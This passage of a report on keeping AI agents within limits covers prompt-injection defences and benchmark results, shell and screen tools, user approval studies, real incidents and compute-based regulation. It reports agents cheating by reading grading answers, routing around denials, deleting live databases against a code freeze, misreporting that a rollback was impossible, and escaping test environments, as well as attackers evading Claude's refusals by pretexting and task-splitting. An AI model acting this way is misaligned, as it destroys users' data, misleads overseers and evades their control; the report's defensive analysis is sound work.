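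AgentDojo suits a design like this. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan after seeing something new. It introduced 60 tasks that all require this. These tasks also include helpful instructions from outsiders, such as a shop's request to log in before paying. Nearly all of the ten defences tested either let too many attacks through or blocked too much useful work. CaMeL lost much of its usefulness because it depends on the first plan. Progent also lost much of its usefulness, because accurate rules are harder to write for a larger set of tools, and the new tasks offered 33 tools on average, compared with AgentDojo's 20.

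### Newer designs and a harder test

SecureClaw adds protection for what the agent reads. For example, a gateway stores an invoice and gives the model a reference number with a short summary, such as the vendor, the amount and the due date. The model can pass the number on but can't open the document. On AgentDojo, Ma and Schmid found that the attack success rate fell from 31.5 to 0.6 percent, while the share of harmless tasks completed fell from 70.1 to 60.8 percent. In a separate test of leaks through final answers and messages between agents, the share of cases with a leak fell from 94 to 3 percent.

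*MetaPermit* (Ma, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) aims to use fixed rules without needing a separate one for every task. For each proposed call, a model answers five multiple-choice questions, including whether the tool serves the user's goal and whether the user's request justifies the arguments. Fixed rules then turn the answers into a decision. Suppose Alice asks her agent to return $1,500 to Bob, but Eve has left a note in the transaction history telling the agent to send the money to her instead. The payment tool serves Alice's goal, but nothing in her request justifies sending money to Eve's account, so the rules block the call.

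No malicious call got through MetaPermit on AgentDojo and AgentDyn, and the agent completed up to 109 percent more tasks than with CaMeL or another earlier defence. The attacks were AgentDojo's five standard templates. An attacker who knew MetaPermit's five questions could write text designed to produce the right answers, at least for the three questions that don't depend on the user's request alone.

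All these attacks are meant to make an agent do something it wasn't asked to do. *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) tests attacks that change the details of the requested task, like the false price on the lamp invoice. In one case, a user asks an agent to settle a dispute over a damaged item and to take the refund amount from the order record, which allows $899.99. The buyer's evidence includes an invented policy that would raise it to $1,074.99. The tests covered 90 such cases on five models. The table gives averages over the models and includes two designs that judge text. ARGUS releases an action only if the request or normal-looking content supports it, and the DRIFT filter deletes suspicious text before the agent reads it.

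| Defence | Attacks that succeeded (%) | Harmless tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.0 | 95.3 |
| Progent | 15.4 | 74.9 |
| ARGUS | 9.8 | 78.9 |
| DRIFT filter | 6.6 | 98.0 |
| CaMeL | 1.3 | 13.3 |

Progent blocked only 5 of the 64 harmful calls the agent made with one model, and 3 of 52 with another. The inflated refund uses the right tool in the right dispute, and the correct amount becomes known only while the agent is working, so rules written from the request seldom exclude a wrong amount. CaMeL stopped nearly all the harmful calls, but it also stopped most of the legitimate work, and an agent that finishes so few tasks gives an attacker few opportunities. Zhang and colleagues wrote CaMeL's rules for these tasks themselves, and more permissive rules might have let the agent finish more of them.

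The DRIFT filter has the best combination of figures, but it is a behavioural safeguard and fails on some wordings. Attacks that stated a new goal got past it and succeeded 2.4 percent of the time, compared with 12.1 percent for those that made a false claim about the facts. Zhang and colleagues suggest accepting each important value only from a source with the authority to set it. Brooker's rule that a refund may never exceed the purchase price applies this idea to one tool in a simple form. It would have stopped the inflated refund if the item cost $899.99.

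### Tools that contain other tools

A short list of permitted tools can still allow almost anything. A command shell is a single tool, but an agent can use it to delete files, install software, contact websites and write new programs. Checking arguments helps little, because a shell's only argument is text that may be a program. The command `python3 setup.py`, for example, looks like routine installation but runs whatever code the file contains.

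*Flowsh* (2026) makes a similar argument about limits on which websites a shell may contact. Blocking a code-hosting site stops an agent that needs to download software from it, but allowing the site gives the agent somewhere to upload secrets. *Flowsh* proposes tracking what each command reads as it runs. Once a command has read a confidential file, the system can restrict where the shell's later output goes, without having to interpret the command.

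Companies still have a strong reason to allow shells. *Is Bash All You Need?* (Mak, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) compared a shell with narrow tools, each of which does one defined job, such as sending a chat message. It also tested a middle option, in which the model writes programs that can act only through the narrow tools. The office tasks came from TheAgentCompany, a collection that simulates a software firm, and APEX-Agents, which covers banking, consulting and law. The table gives average scores in percent.

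| Tools | TheAgentCompany, Opus 4.8 | TheAgentCompany, GPT-5.5 | APEX-Agents, Opus 4.8 | APEX-Agents, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow tools, called one at a time | 44.9 | 45.3 | 41.1 | 39.8 |
| Programs limited to the narrow tools | 52.9 | 45.1 | 40.1 | 37.8 |
| Shell only | 69.4 | 67.1 | 48.5 | 44.6 |

The shell was also cheaper. On TheAgentCompany, Opus 4.8 cost $1.20 a task with the narrow tools and $0.37 with the shell. The difference in scores was much smaller for professional documents than for software work, and in corporate law the choice of tools hardly affected them. Some of the shell's advantage may arise because the 60 narrow tools that Mak and colleagues built for TheAgentCompany didn't cover everything a shell could reach. A company with better narrow tools might lose less by withholding the shell.

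During development, agents with a shell also found ways to cheat. Some copied answers from the public grading scripts, and others read the files behind the simulated colleagues instead of asking them questions. Mak and colleagues blocked both methods before the reported runs, so this cheating doesn't explain the scores. But the shell let agents read the grading answers even though no one had listed that as a tool, and the researchers blocked it only after seeing agents do it. They recommend a shell where a company can isolate it, and programs limited to narrow tools where security rules require a fixed list.

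The same problem arises when an agent operates a screen. A click can accept a cookie notice, pay a bill or delete a folder, but the tool call may contain only a position on the screen. Shi and colleagues say that Progent can't yet handle such tools. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) extends CaMeL to these tools, but a fake cookie banner could still trick the agent into a harmful click. A second check of what was on the screen raised the amount of text processed to 6.57 times that of an unprotected agent, and it did not reliably distinguish fake banners from real ones.

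### Who writes the rules

Every fixed check depends on its rules being right. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) stresses that the strong guarantees of these systems hold only if the policy is correct, and that nobody has a reliable way to translate plain language into one. Brooker describes an Amazon service that attempts this translation, because most people don't want to learn a formal rule language.

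Engineers who know the system can write very good rules. On ASB, another collection of attacks, 3.9 percent succeeded against Progent's model-written rules, but none succeeded against rules that Shi and colleagues improved by hand. Most of the successful attacks involved an attacker's tool whose name and description closely resembled those of a harmless one. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), which critiques Progent, points out that writing rules by hand takes time and can introduce mistakes. It adds that a model updating the rules may loosen them after reading an attacker's text. The solver detects the loosening, but somebody still has to reject the change.

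Having a model judge each call directly can also block useful work. In *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), a small model reduced successful attacks on AgentDojo, but only by blocking 78 percent of the agent's proposed calls. A larger model that blocked fewer calls had no detectable effect. Both models were weak by current standards, and a better one would probably block fewer harmless calls.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested letting users write the rules themselves, with 113 people who didn't work in software. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group approved or refused every action, and a second did so only for actions that a model had flagged. A third group first set rules of "allow", "ask"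 or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

The group that wrote rules blocked about 40 percent of the unrequested actions, compared with 60 percent for the group that decided everything and 54 percent for the group helped by a model. The rule writers chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions, and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions when asked about them. Fatigue probably doesn't explain this, because they answered about 11 questions each, while the group that blocked the most answered 18. Perhaps having written rules made them feel protected. Yan also added participants to the rule-writing group after random assignment ended, so the groups may have differed from the start.

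The model in the second group had flagged all seven unrequested actions, so most of the failures in that group came from people approving actions it had rightly flagged. Refusing everything it flagged would have stopped all seven, but would also have blocked three actions that the task required. These results come from one model on one scripted day. In a separate test, Yan had a model sort tools into categories so that software could apply "never" rules, and this method failed to stop 14 percent of the tools those rules should have blocked.

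### How approvals wear out

An eleven-minute study can't show how people respond after months of questions. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed people who review code written by agents. Among reviewers whose approval rate changed noticeably, 65 percent became more likely to approve and 35 percent less likely. They also put less effort into their comments, which fits habit better than earned trust, though they may have learned, correctly, that the code was good.

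*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging or mishandling files and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports, users had switched on automatic approval, often because they would otherwise have faced hundreds of approval requests in a session. In 31, the approval request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. Reports of harm can't show how often automatic approval causes no trouble, but they do show why user approval is a poor final safeguard.

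A person's refusal may not stop an agent either. According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software workers, agents look for another route after someone denies a request. This is useful when the agent can do the job without the sensitive file. But if the person objected to the agent's purpose rather than to its use of that file, the agent may pursue that purpose anyway, and a shell gives it many other ways to do so.

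The obvious remedy is to ask for approval less often. Only 6 percent of Progent's rule changes on AgentDojo widened the agent's permissions and so needed approval. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) favours asking only about risky actions, but found no product that did so. A company can also replace some questions with fixed rules. When paying the lamp supplier, it could allow payments below £500 to a registered account without asking a clerk, and refuse all payments to unregistered accounts.

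### The dispute over fixed limits

Growing evidence about models' own resistance to attack has strengthened Brooker's case for a fixed layer outside the model. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 as a coding agent, which show that an attacker succeeded 4.7 percent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 percent with ten and 63 percent with a hundred. Repeated attempts don't change the outcome of a rule that blocks unregistered accounts.

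Critics reply that someone has to foresee what the rule should cover. Ma, Hariri and colleagues argue that a fixed rule for a payment tool can't distinguish Bob from Eve unless it lists every legitimate payee. This objection is weak for the company with the lamps, which already has a supplier register and good reasons to maintain it, but stronger for Alice, who may owe money to anybody. A daily ceiling needs no list of payees, but a ceiling high enough to let Alice pay Bob $1,500 also lets Eve steal $1,500.

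*Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (2026) accepts that fixed enforcement is necessary but considers it too coarse on its own, because it can block an unapproved address but can't stop an agent from sending too much information to an approved one. It proposes specifying what information may flow to whom and having the network enforce those rules. The tests support this more for information than for money, because even a crude ceiling limits a financial loss, while a single approved message can contain the whole customer list.

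The loss of useful work is a more serious objection, and the results on AgentDyn and on tampered tasks support it. An operator who sees an agent finish one task in seven will probably turn the protection off. Fixed rules therefore seem most practical for the few actions that could do serious damage, with looser controls on the rest.

### Standards for describing tools

A rule can check an argument reliably only if the software has accurate information about what the tool accepts and does. Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared format in which each tool has a name, a description and a machine-readable list of its inputs. *Bounded Capabilities for Agent Tool Interfaces* (Pelov, 2026) identifies four gaps in MCP. The paper is a working draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes technical standards for the internet.

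The first gap is that a tool's description may be almost empty. A payment tool's description can specify that its inputs are an account number and an amount, or only that it takes some structured data. MCP permits both and has no way to mark which tools are fully described, so a cautious operator has to treat every tool as incompletely described. No independent party confirms that a tool behaves as its maker describes, either.

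Descriptions can also change after someone has approved them. A company might review the payment tool on Monday, and on Tuesday the supplier might add an input that overrides the registered account. MCP recommends that suppliers announce such changes but doesn't require it, and a description has no version number or digital fingerprint that software could use to detect a change. Robot makers, by contrast, have to tell integrators which tests to repeat after a change that could affect safety.

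The last gap is that tools report errors as ordinary text. After a failed payment, the operator's software needs to determine whether the money left the account and whether trying again is safe. MCP has no standard field for either answer, so a model has to infer both from the error's wording, which an attacker may be able to influence.

Pelov's draft considers whether makers of tools with predictable inputs and outputs should be able to declare them a separate class, with a fingerprint that ties each approval to the exact description somebody reviewed. Pelov deliberately proposes no solution but has built a prototype from existing components, which suggests that the obstacle is agreement more than engineering. The draft has no official standing and expires on 4 January 2027 unless someone renews or replaces it. Even a complete description of a tool would not reveal that an invoice contained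 a false price, and a shell would remain open-ended however carefully its maker described it.

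## What deployed AI agents show about where limits held

Agents in AgentDojo and similar tests work for invented companies, so a wrong payment loses no real money, but agents with access to real databases have caused real losses. Judging a limit from such an incident requires knowing what the limit was, where in the system it was placed, what happened, and what would have stopped the harm.

### Coding agents that deleted live data

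In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an app with an agent from Replit, whose service creates software from users' descriptions. Nine days into the work, the agent deleted the app's database of business executives' contact details, even though Lemkin had declared a code freeze, an instruction to change nothing. *The Loss of Control Playbook* appears to cite this accident. The freeze was a behavioural safeguard because it was only text for the model to read.

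No limit outside the model kept Replit's coding agent away from live data. At the time, Replit used one database for previewing, testing and running an app, according to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*. An agent that could change test data, as any coding agent must, could therefore also delete live data.

The damage was modest, since the app was a demonstration and Lemkin put his loss at about 100 hours of work. The agent had wrongly told him that a rollback, which returns a database to an earlier state, wouldn't work. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered the data himself, whereas an article quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a University of Alicante blog post, credits Replit. Either way, an owner who believed the agent would have given up on data that still existed. After an accident, the database's records are a better guide to what can be saved than the agent's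 account.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote in a post, which NDTV reproduces, that such a deletion "should never be possible". He announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from live ones, which replaces an instruction with an environment limit. Replit also promised a planning-only mode, in which people can discuss changes with the agent without risking their code, and better ways to restore lost data. Restoring data lowers $h_i$, the most harm that one call can do, though it doesn't prevent a deletion.

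Separate databases protect live data only if the agent's credential doesn't work on both. PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, had a staging environment, a copy of its system for testing changes. In April 2026, a Cursor coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 was doing a routine job there when a credential failed to match. AI Incident Database's *Report 7311* (2026) describes how the agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider, without asking anyone.

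PocketOS's founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that a single call by an AI agent deleted the company's live database and all the backups stored at the volume level. The deletion took nine seconds, according to the OECD's public monitor entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), so nobody watching the agent could realistically have stepped in. The outage lasted 30 hours.

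Railway carried out the call, so the agent's credential must have allowed it to delete live data, although its job concerned only the staging copy. A credential restricted to staging would have stopped the deletion. Backups held under a different credential would have made the deletion much less serious. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* faults Railway for letting one call remove both the live data and the backups.

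Railway eventually restored the data. It also widened its 48-hour delayed-deletion policy, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*. A delay is a good environment limit because it applies whichever model or person sends the call, and it hardly interferes with useful work, since few customers need a deletion to become final immediately. But it only helps if somebody notices the mistake in time and the agent's credential doesn't allow it to cancel the delay.

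### Tests that reached real companies

An isolated test environment is also an environment limit, and in 2026 two leading AI companies found that theirs had failed. In July, OpenAI disclosed that an agent it was testing had escaped its test environment and entered the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its test runs in which a model might have reached the internet. In three of them, Claude had broken into the real systems of outside organisations.

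The earliest of the three break-ins dated from April, and The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic is second major AI company to reveal its systems hacked other* (2026) reports that all three had gone undetected. Anthropic's own transcripts had contained the evidence for up to three months before the company checked them for break-ins.

Ross McKerchar, of the security company Sophos, treats the OpenAI case mainly as a failure of containment and thinks Anthropic's disclosure holds the same lessons. In his view, decades-old security practices still determine the outcome. He seems right about the remedy, because a test machine with no route to the internet can't reach another company, however capable the model is. But both companies specialise in this technology and had meant to confine their tests, so an operator shouldn't assume that an environment is closed until someone has tried to get out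 of it.

### The 2025 espionage campaign

An attacker deliberately looks for the destructive calls that a coding agent may make by chance. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, November 2025) describes a group that used Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsored the group. According to a summary of the report by the law firm Paul, Weiss, Claude carried out 80 to 90 percent of the operation independently.

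The limits in place were Claude's trained refusals and Anthropic's monitoring. The attackers got past the refusals by posing as a security firm testing its clients' defences and by splitting the work into parts that looked harmless. They relied on ordinary tools, so a list of permitted tools would have helped little. A model that couldn't do such work would have been useless to the attackers, but also to real security firms.

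Monitoring ended the campaign only after the attackers had got into a small number of organisations. Most of the 30 targets apparently weren't breached. Their own defences may have held, which would be evidence for environment limits, or Anthropic may have closed the accounts before the attackers could break in. Outsiders can't tell which, because Anthropic's report contains little technical data and doesn't identify the victims or the amount taken. Qasim (2025) discusses these omissions in *AI misuse fears grow after Anthropic reports China-linked cyber campaign*.

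Closing an account also leaves an attacker free to use other companies' models. *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026) briefly mentions a more recent campaign that reportedly used agents running on both Claude Code and models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The hacker targeted more than 1,200 business websites over several weeks and broke into more than 100. If Anthropic had cut off this hacker, the DeepSeek agents could have carried on, whereas better security on the websites would have worked against both sets of agents.

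### Anthropic's business systems

In October 2026, AI agents run by the security startup Cathedral entered some of Anthropic's business systems. The limits that failed were Anthropic's access controls, which were part of the agents' environment. Anthropic says Cathedral had spent several days trying and failing to break into its software directly. The agents then turned to flaws in software that Anthropic buys from other companies for sales and administration. Cathedral says they found a way in within 12 hours.

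Both sides roughly agree on that much but disagree about how serious it was. Cathedral's draft report, which the Washington Post reviewed, lists meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and messages from Slack, the workplace chat service. Anthropic says the researchers reached a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems containing business contacts and some basic account records, but no customer conversations, source code or model weights (the trained parameters).

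Anthropic also says its monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day, according to Crónica Viva's *EEUU* (2026). Anthropic accuses Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national security. It also accuses Cathedral of breaking the rules of Anthropic's bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding flaws, by not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral replies that it followed good research practice and kept its access to data to an absolute minimum, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese news report.

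If Cathedral's defence is true, it weakens Anthropic's most reassuring point. The model weights may have stayed safe because further barriers protected them, or because Cathedral's agents stopped looking. Only an attempt to go further would show which. Both companies also stand to gain from their versions, since Cathedral sells protection against this kind of attack and Anthropic has to reassure its customers.

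Alex Stamos, head of information security at the AI coding company Cognition, reviewed the report at the Post's request. He thought the researchers had found a significant problem and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better. He also thought that outside applications connected to company systems are a difficulty for everyone. Such an application can become a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler.

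Narrower permissions for each outside application would have limited what the agents could reach, even with the flaws unfixed. Anthropic disabled the affected software until the supplier confirmed a fix. That deals with the known flaws, but a company with fifty suppliers may have many others. Complete mediation requires checking every access, so a strong check at the main entry point isn't enough if a sales application has a separate way in.

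### One model under different limits

Anthropic also puts limits on its own most capable models. In June 2026 it released one model under two names (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Anyone could use Fable 5, whose misuse classifiers passed flagged requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 was for approved organisations. The table shows the arrangement at launch, including a programme for biologists that Anthropic planned to open later.

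| Who has access | Cybersecurity requests | Biology and chemistry requests |
|---|---|---|
| The public (Fable 5) | Go to Opus 4.8 if flagged | Mostly go to Opus 4.8 |
| Approved cyber defenders (Mythos 5) | Safeguards lifted | Safeguards stay on |
| Approved biologists (planned) | Safeguards stay on | Safeguards removed |

The arrangement is like selling one robot arm with two force settings. Opus 4.8's lower ability is an intrinsic cap on the answer only when a classifier flags the request. If the classifier misses a request it should have flagged, the user gets the full ability of the stronger model. The arrangement is therefore a behavioural safeguard with a cap behind it, and it is only as reliable as the classifiers.

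In Anthropic's tests, those classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress on a set of offensive hacking tasks. An outside partner sent it harmful requests about cyberattacks, some disguised with one of 30 publicly known techniques, and it complied with none. More than 1,000 hours of testing in a bug bounty produced no universal jailbreak, a method that makes a model behave as if it had no safeguards. However, a hundred attackers working full time would put in 1,000 hours in less than two days. The UK's AI Security Institute also made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a short first round of tests.

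It soon emerged that researchers at Amazon had found a narrower bypass that got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Three days after the launch, the US government restricted foreigners' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. An operator can enforce such a rule only as precisely as it can identify its users, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check their nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Some US organisations got Mythos 5 back in late June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

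Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the bypass gave attackers little. Opus 4.8 and other weaker models found the same flaws, and every model tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. This is a good argument about that bypass, because an attacker gains nothing from a stronger model that does only what a weaker one can. It doesn't show that the classifiers would stop a bypass that exposed abilities the weaker models lack.

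Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time. An attacker who keeps trying may still get through, but Anthropic could notice an account that repeatedly sets off the classifier. Anthropic also keeps records of all use of these models for 30 days, partly to catch attacks spread over many requests. This should help against attackers who use one account, but is less likely to help when the work is split across accounts that Anthropic can't connect.

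The safeguards also block legitimate work. At launch they affected fewer than 5 percent of sessions, and the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding. Anthropic says it deliberately blocks many requests that are probably innocent, so that a bypass that gets slightly past the boundary reaches nothing dangerous. This is another example of the Misuse-Use Tradeoff, and most of the burden falls on security staff and biologists.

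Users are told when one of these classifiers sends their request to Opus 4.8. At launch, though, users weren't told when other measures made Claude less effective at requests about building leading AI models, according to a passage from Anthropic's technical documentation quoted in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026). An outside tester could mistake such a safeguard for a lack of ability and record an intrinsic limit that the model doesn't have.

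Anthropic kept the basic arrangement for the versions it released in November 2026. Fable and Mythos still share the same underlying model, and organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anthropic had meanwhile changed the biology safeguards to reduce false alarms, according to *Claude Fable 5.2*. The June results therefore concern a different model and partly different safeguards, so a careful buyer would want new tests, as DGUV does after a robot is refitted.

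### A short list of prescriptions

A company can avoid the problem of judging requests by allowing an agent only a few actions, all of them fairly safe. For example, an AI system could be allowed to prescribe acne treatments without a doctor's visit, but only from a short list of creams.

The list limits how badly a prescription can go wrong. If the prescribing software rejects any drug not on it, the system can't order an opioid, whatever a patient types. A list that existed only in the model's instructions would be much weaker. Neither kind of list ensures that the patient has acne. Someone with another skin disease could get a useless cream and lose weeks before seeing a doctor, and some acne creams are unsuitable during pregnancy.

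Physicians would have to catch such mistakes. Suppose a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample. After the first 100 patients, the physician's review would come too late to stop a bad prescription and could only correct it or lead someone to switch the system off.

The early stages would be too small to rule out uncommon errors. If the system made a serious mistake with 3 percent of patients, there would still be about a 5 percent chance of seeing none among the first 100. With 500 patients, an error rate of 0.6 percent would have about the same chance of going unseen. That may be good enough for acne creams, since the list keeps the likely harm small, but it wouldn't justify loosening the review of more dangerous drugs.

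How much a list limits an agent depends on what the agent may do with each item as well as on the number of items. For example, a system that could only renew prescriptions might safely cover a much longer list of medicines, because a renewal continues a treatment that somebody has already prescribed.

### Gaps in the record

Most public reports about agents exist because something went wrong. When a bank refuses an agent's payment or a database rejects a deletion, the refusal is usually recorded only in an unpublished log. The kind of limit with the fewest reported failures therefore isn't necessarily the safest. Environment limits may have prevented thousands of accidents, or few agents may ever have tested them.

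Public accounts also seldom list the permissions an agent held. With PocketOS, one can infer a good deal about them because the deletion went through, but in most cases it is hard to separate a poor decision by the model from a credential that allowed too much. Judgements about what would have stopped an accident are also untested. Robot researchers can repeat a collision with a different tool or speed, but nobody has published a rerun of the PocketOS deletion with a narrower credential.

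Nobody publishes an accident rate per agent either, not even one as rough as the German rate for industrial robots. Anthropic's review of its tests comes closest, with three break-ins in 141,006 runs, or about one in 47,000. With so few events, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about one in 230,000 to one in 16,000 due to chance alone. The figure also comes from test runs, in some of which the model was presumably asked to attack something, and it includes only the break-ins that Anthropic found.

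Rates per action would be easier to collect than rates per agent, because the services that agents act on already record each request. A cloud provider that delays deletions by 48 hours could report how many its customers reverse in that time, and how many of the reversed deletions came from agents.

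## Where laws and company policies place limits on AI capability

The main AI laws in Europe and California impose their heaviest duties based on the number of operations used to train a model. Developers do most of that training before anyone connects the model to a search engine or a bank account.

### Training compute as a trigger

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations (European Commission, *Article 51*). The Act classes such a model as posing systemic risk. Its developer must notify the EU's AI Office within two weeks (Hannes Snellman, *Recital 112*), then assess and reduce the risks. The developer can contest the presumption (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, 2025).

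California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold ten times higher, at $10^{26}$ operations. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that this total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. The most advanced developers must publish a safety framework and transparency reports, report critical incidents and protect whistleblowers, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* reports that the final law left out earlier proposals to require outside audits and a "kill switch" for some AI systems.

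*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, estimates that 16 Nvidia H100 chips perform $10^{22}$ operations in about a week. At that rate, 1,000 chips would take 16 weeks to reach the European threshold and about three years to reach the Californian one.

Regulators use the two thresholds to identify which developers to watch. Neither threshold caps capability, because a developer that meets its duties may train a model as large as it can afford.

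They also hardly count tools. Fine-tuning a model to use a search engine adds slightly to California's training compute total, but connecting the search engine adds nothing. Yet SB 53 aims to prevent harms that depend heavily on tools. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists among them a cyberattack carried out without meaningful human intervention. The California Legislature recognised part of the problem in *California SB 53* (2025), which acknowledges that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks too, and that addressing this may require another law.

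The European Commission can classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk after an overall assessment. Its *Recital 111* lists the model's autonomy and "the tools it has access to" among the factors to weigh. The threshold applies automatically, but officials consider tools only if they decide to assess a particular model.

### Proposals for hard caps

Some proposals would turn the thresholds into prohibitions. A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants to halt work on superintelligence until it can be done safely, would ban training runs above $10^{24}$ operations and monitor those above $10^{22}$. Developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above the proposed limit by mid-2025, so the treaty would also forbid further training of existing models with more than $10^{23}$ operations. Its drafters would have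 preferred a limit based on what the trained system can do.

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist, proposed in 2025 to cap the computation used to run AI systems as well as to train them. No AI output could depend on more than $10^{27}$ operations in total, and no system could run faster than $10^{20}$ operations a second, roughly the speed of 100,000 H100 chips. Governments could adjust both limits. Aguirre wanted the limits to be hard and unambiguous because officials would have to verify them in rival countries.

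His method of counting is unusually broad. The total for any output includes training the model, running it, preparing its data, and training and running every other model that contributed. If a shop's refund agent asks a second model whether a lamp broke in transit, both models count. An agent could get round an intrinsic cap on itself by delegating to a larger model, but it couldn't get round this cap that way. The count starts again only where a person has significantly changed the material.

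But total computation doesn't measure the effects of an agent's actions. An agent needs no more computation to issue a huge refund than a small one. Giving it a key to the company's bank account, or a short program that solves a puzzle the model can't, adds almost nothing to the total. Aguirre accepts that compute is only a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. He expects his caps to prevent runaway superintelligence, but not every system that could do serious harm, so he would add strict legal liability for AI that is highly capable, autonomous and general.

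### Capability gained after training

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, gave regulators a way to express the value of a tool in the same unit as their thresholds. Suppose a model trained with compute $C$ gets a certain score once it has a tool. Let $C'$ be the compute needed to train a model that gets the same score without the tool. The compute-equivalent gain is

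$$\text{CEG} = \frac{C'}{C}$$

The researchers calculated it from other people's published results. The table gives the compute used to prepare the model as a share of its original training compute, and the compute used to run it as a multiple of what running it took before.

| Addition | Compute-equivalent gain | Cost of preparing the model | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator, search engine and other tools (Toolformer) | More than 20 | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
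| Web browser (WebGPT) | More than 13 | About 0.01% | Unchanged |
| Asking the model to think step by step | More than 9 | None | 10 times |
| An agent harness for programming (LATS) | More than 10 | None | About 80 times |

A model trained with $10^{24}$ operations is at a tenth of the European threshold. Teaching it to use Toolformer's set of tools raises the total to about $1.001 \times 10^{24}$. If the tools help on suitable tasks as much as a 20-fold increase in training compute would, the model performs those tasks like one trained with $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations, twice the threshold.

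The restriction to suitable tasks is important because Toolformer's gain applies to questions about facts, arithmetic and dates, while more training improves a model at nearly everything. The factor of 20 also comes from a comparison with GPT-3, which its developers trained on less text than was ideal for its size, so a better-trained model might have matched Toolformer with a smaller increase in training. Davidson and colleagues put little confidence in any single estimate, but they are more confident that most of the additions they studied were worth more than a fivefold increase in training and usually cost less than 1 percent as much as training the original model. Thousands of people could therefore afford to improve a frontier model, even though almost no one could afford to train one.

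One proposal is a safety buffer, which means taking protective measures before a model reaches the level of ability considered dangerous. The size of the buffer is hard to choose. Dividing the European threshold by 20 gives $5 \times 10^{23}$ operations, which would cover many models that nobody worries about. That buffer would still be too small for a tool that improves a model as much as 100 times more training compute would.

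### Spending more on each answer

A user can also improve a model's answers by letting it reason for longer or make many attempts. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, argues that this threatens the whole approach of regulating by training compute. He offers a rule of thumb in which each tenfold increase in running compute is worth 0.7 of a tenfold increase in training. A model trained with $10^{24}$ operations and run with 10,000 times the usual compute then has an effective exponent of

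$$24 + 0.7 \times 4 = 26.8$$

That puts it close to a model trained with $10^{27}$ operations. Few people could afford this for every question, but an attacker might need it for only one.

Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, checked the idea against published test scores and is less worried. The paper estimates that cutting training compute by a factor of 10 requires about 25 times as much compute to run the model. Its example is a model that needed 1.6 million tokens to match the score another reached with 111,300. That is only about 14 times as many tokens, so the true factor may be lower than 25.

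The factor of 25 is close to what Ord's rule gives in reverse, since $10^{1/0.7}$ is about 27. The two therefore agree on the exchange rate but disagree about how far the exchange can go. In Ruiloba Portilla's data, scores levelled off beyond a certain number of tokens in every period, and models with more training did better at any budget. A small model would stop improving long before using 10,000 times the normal compute.

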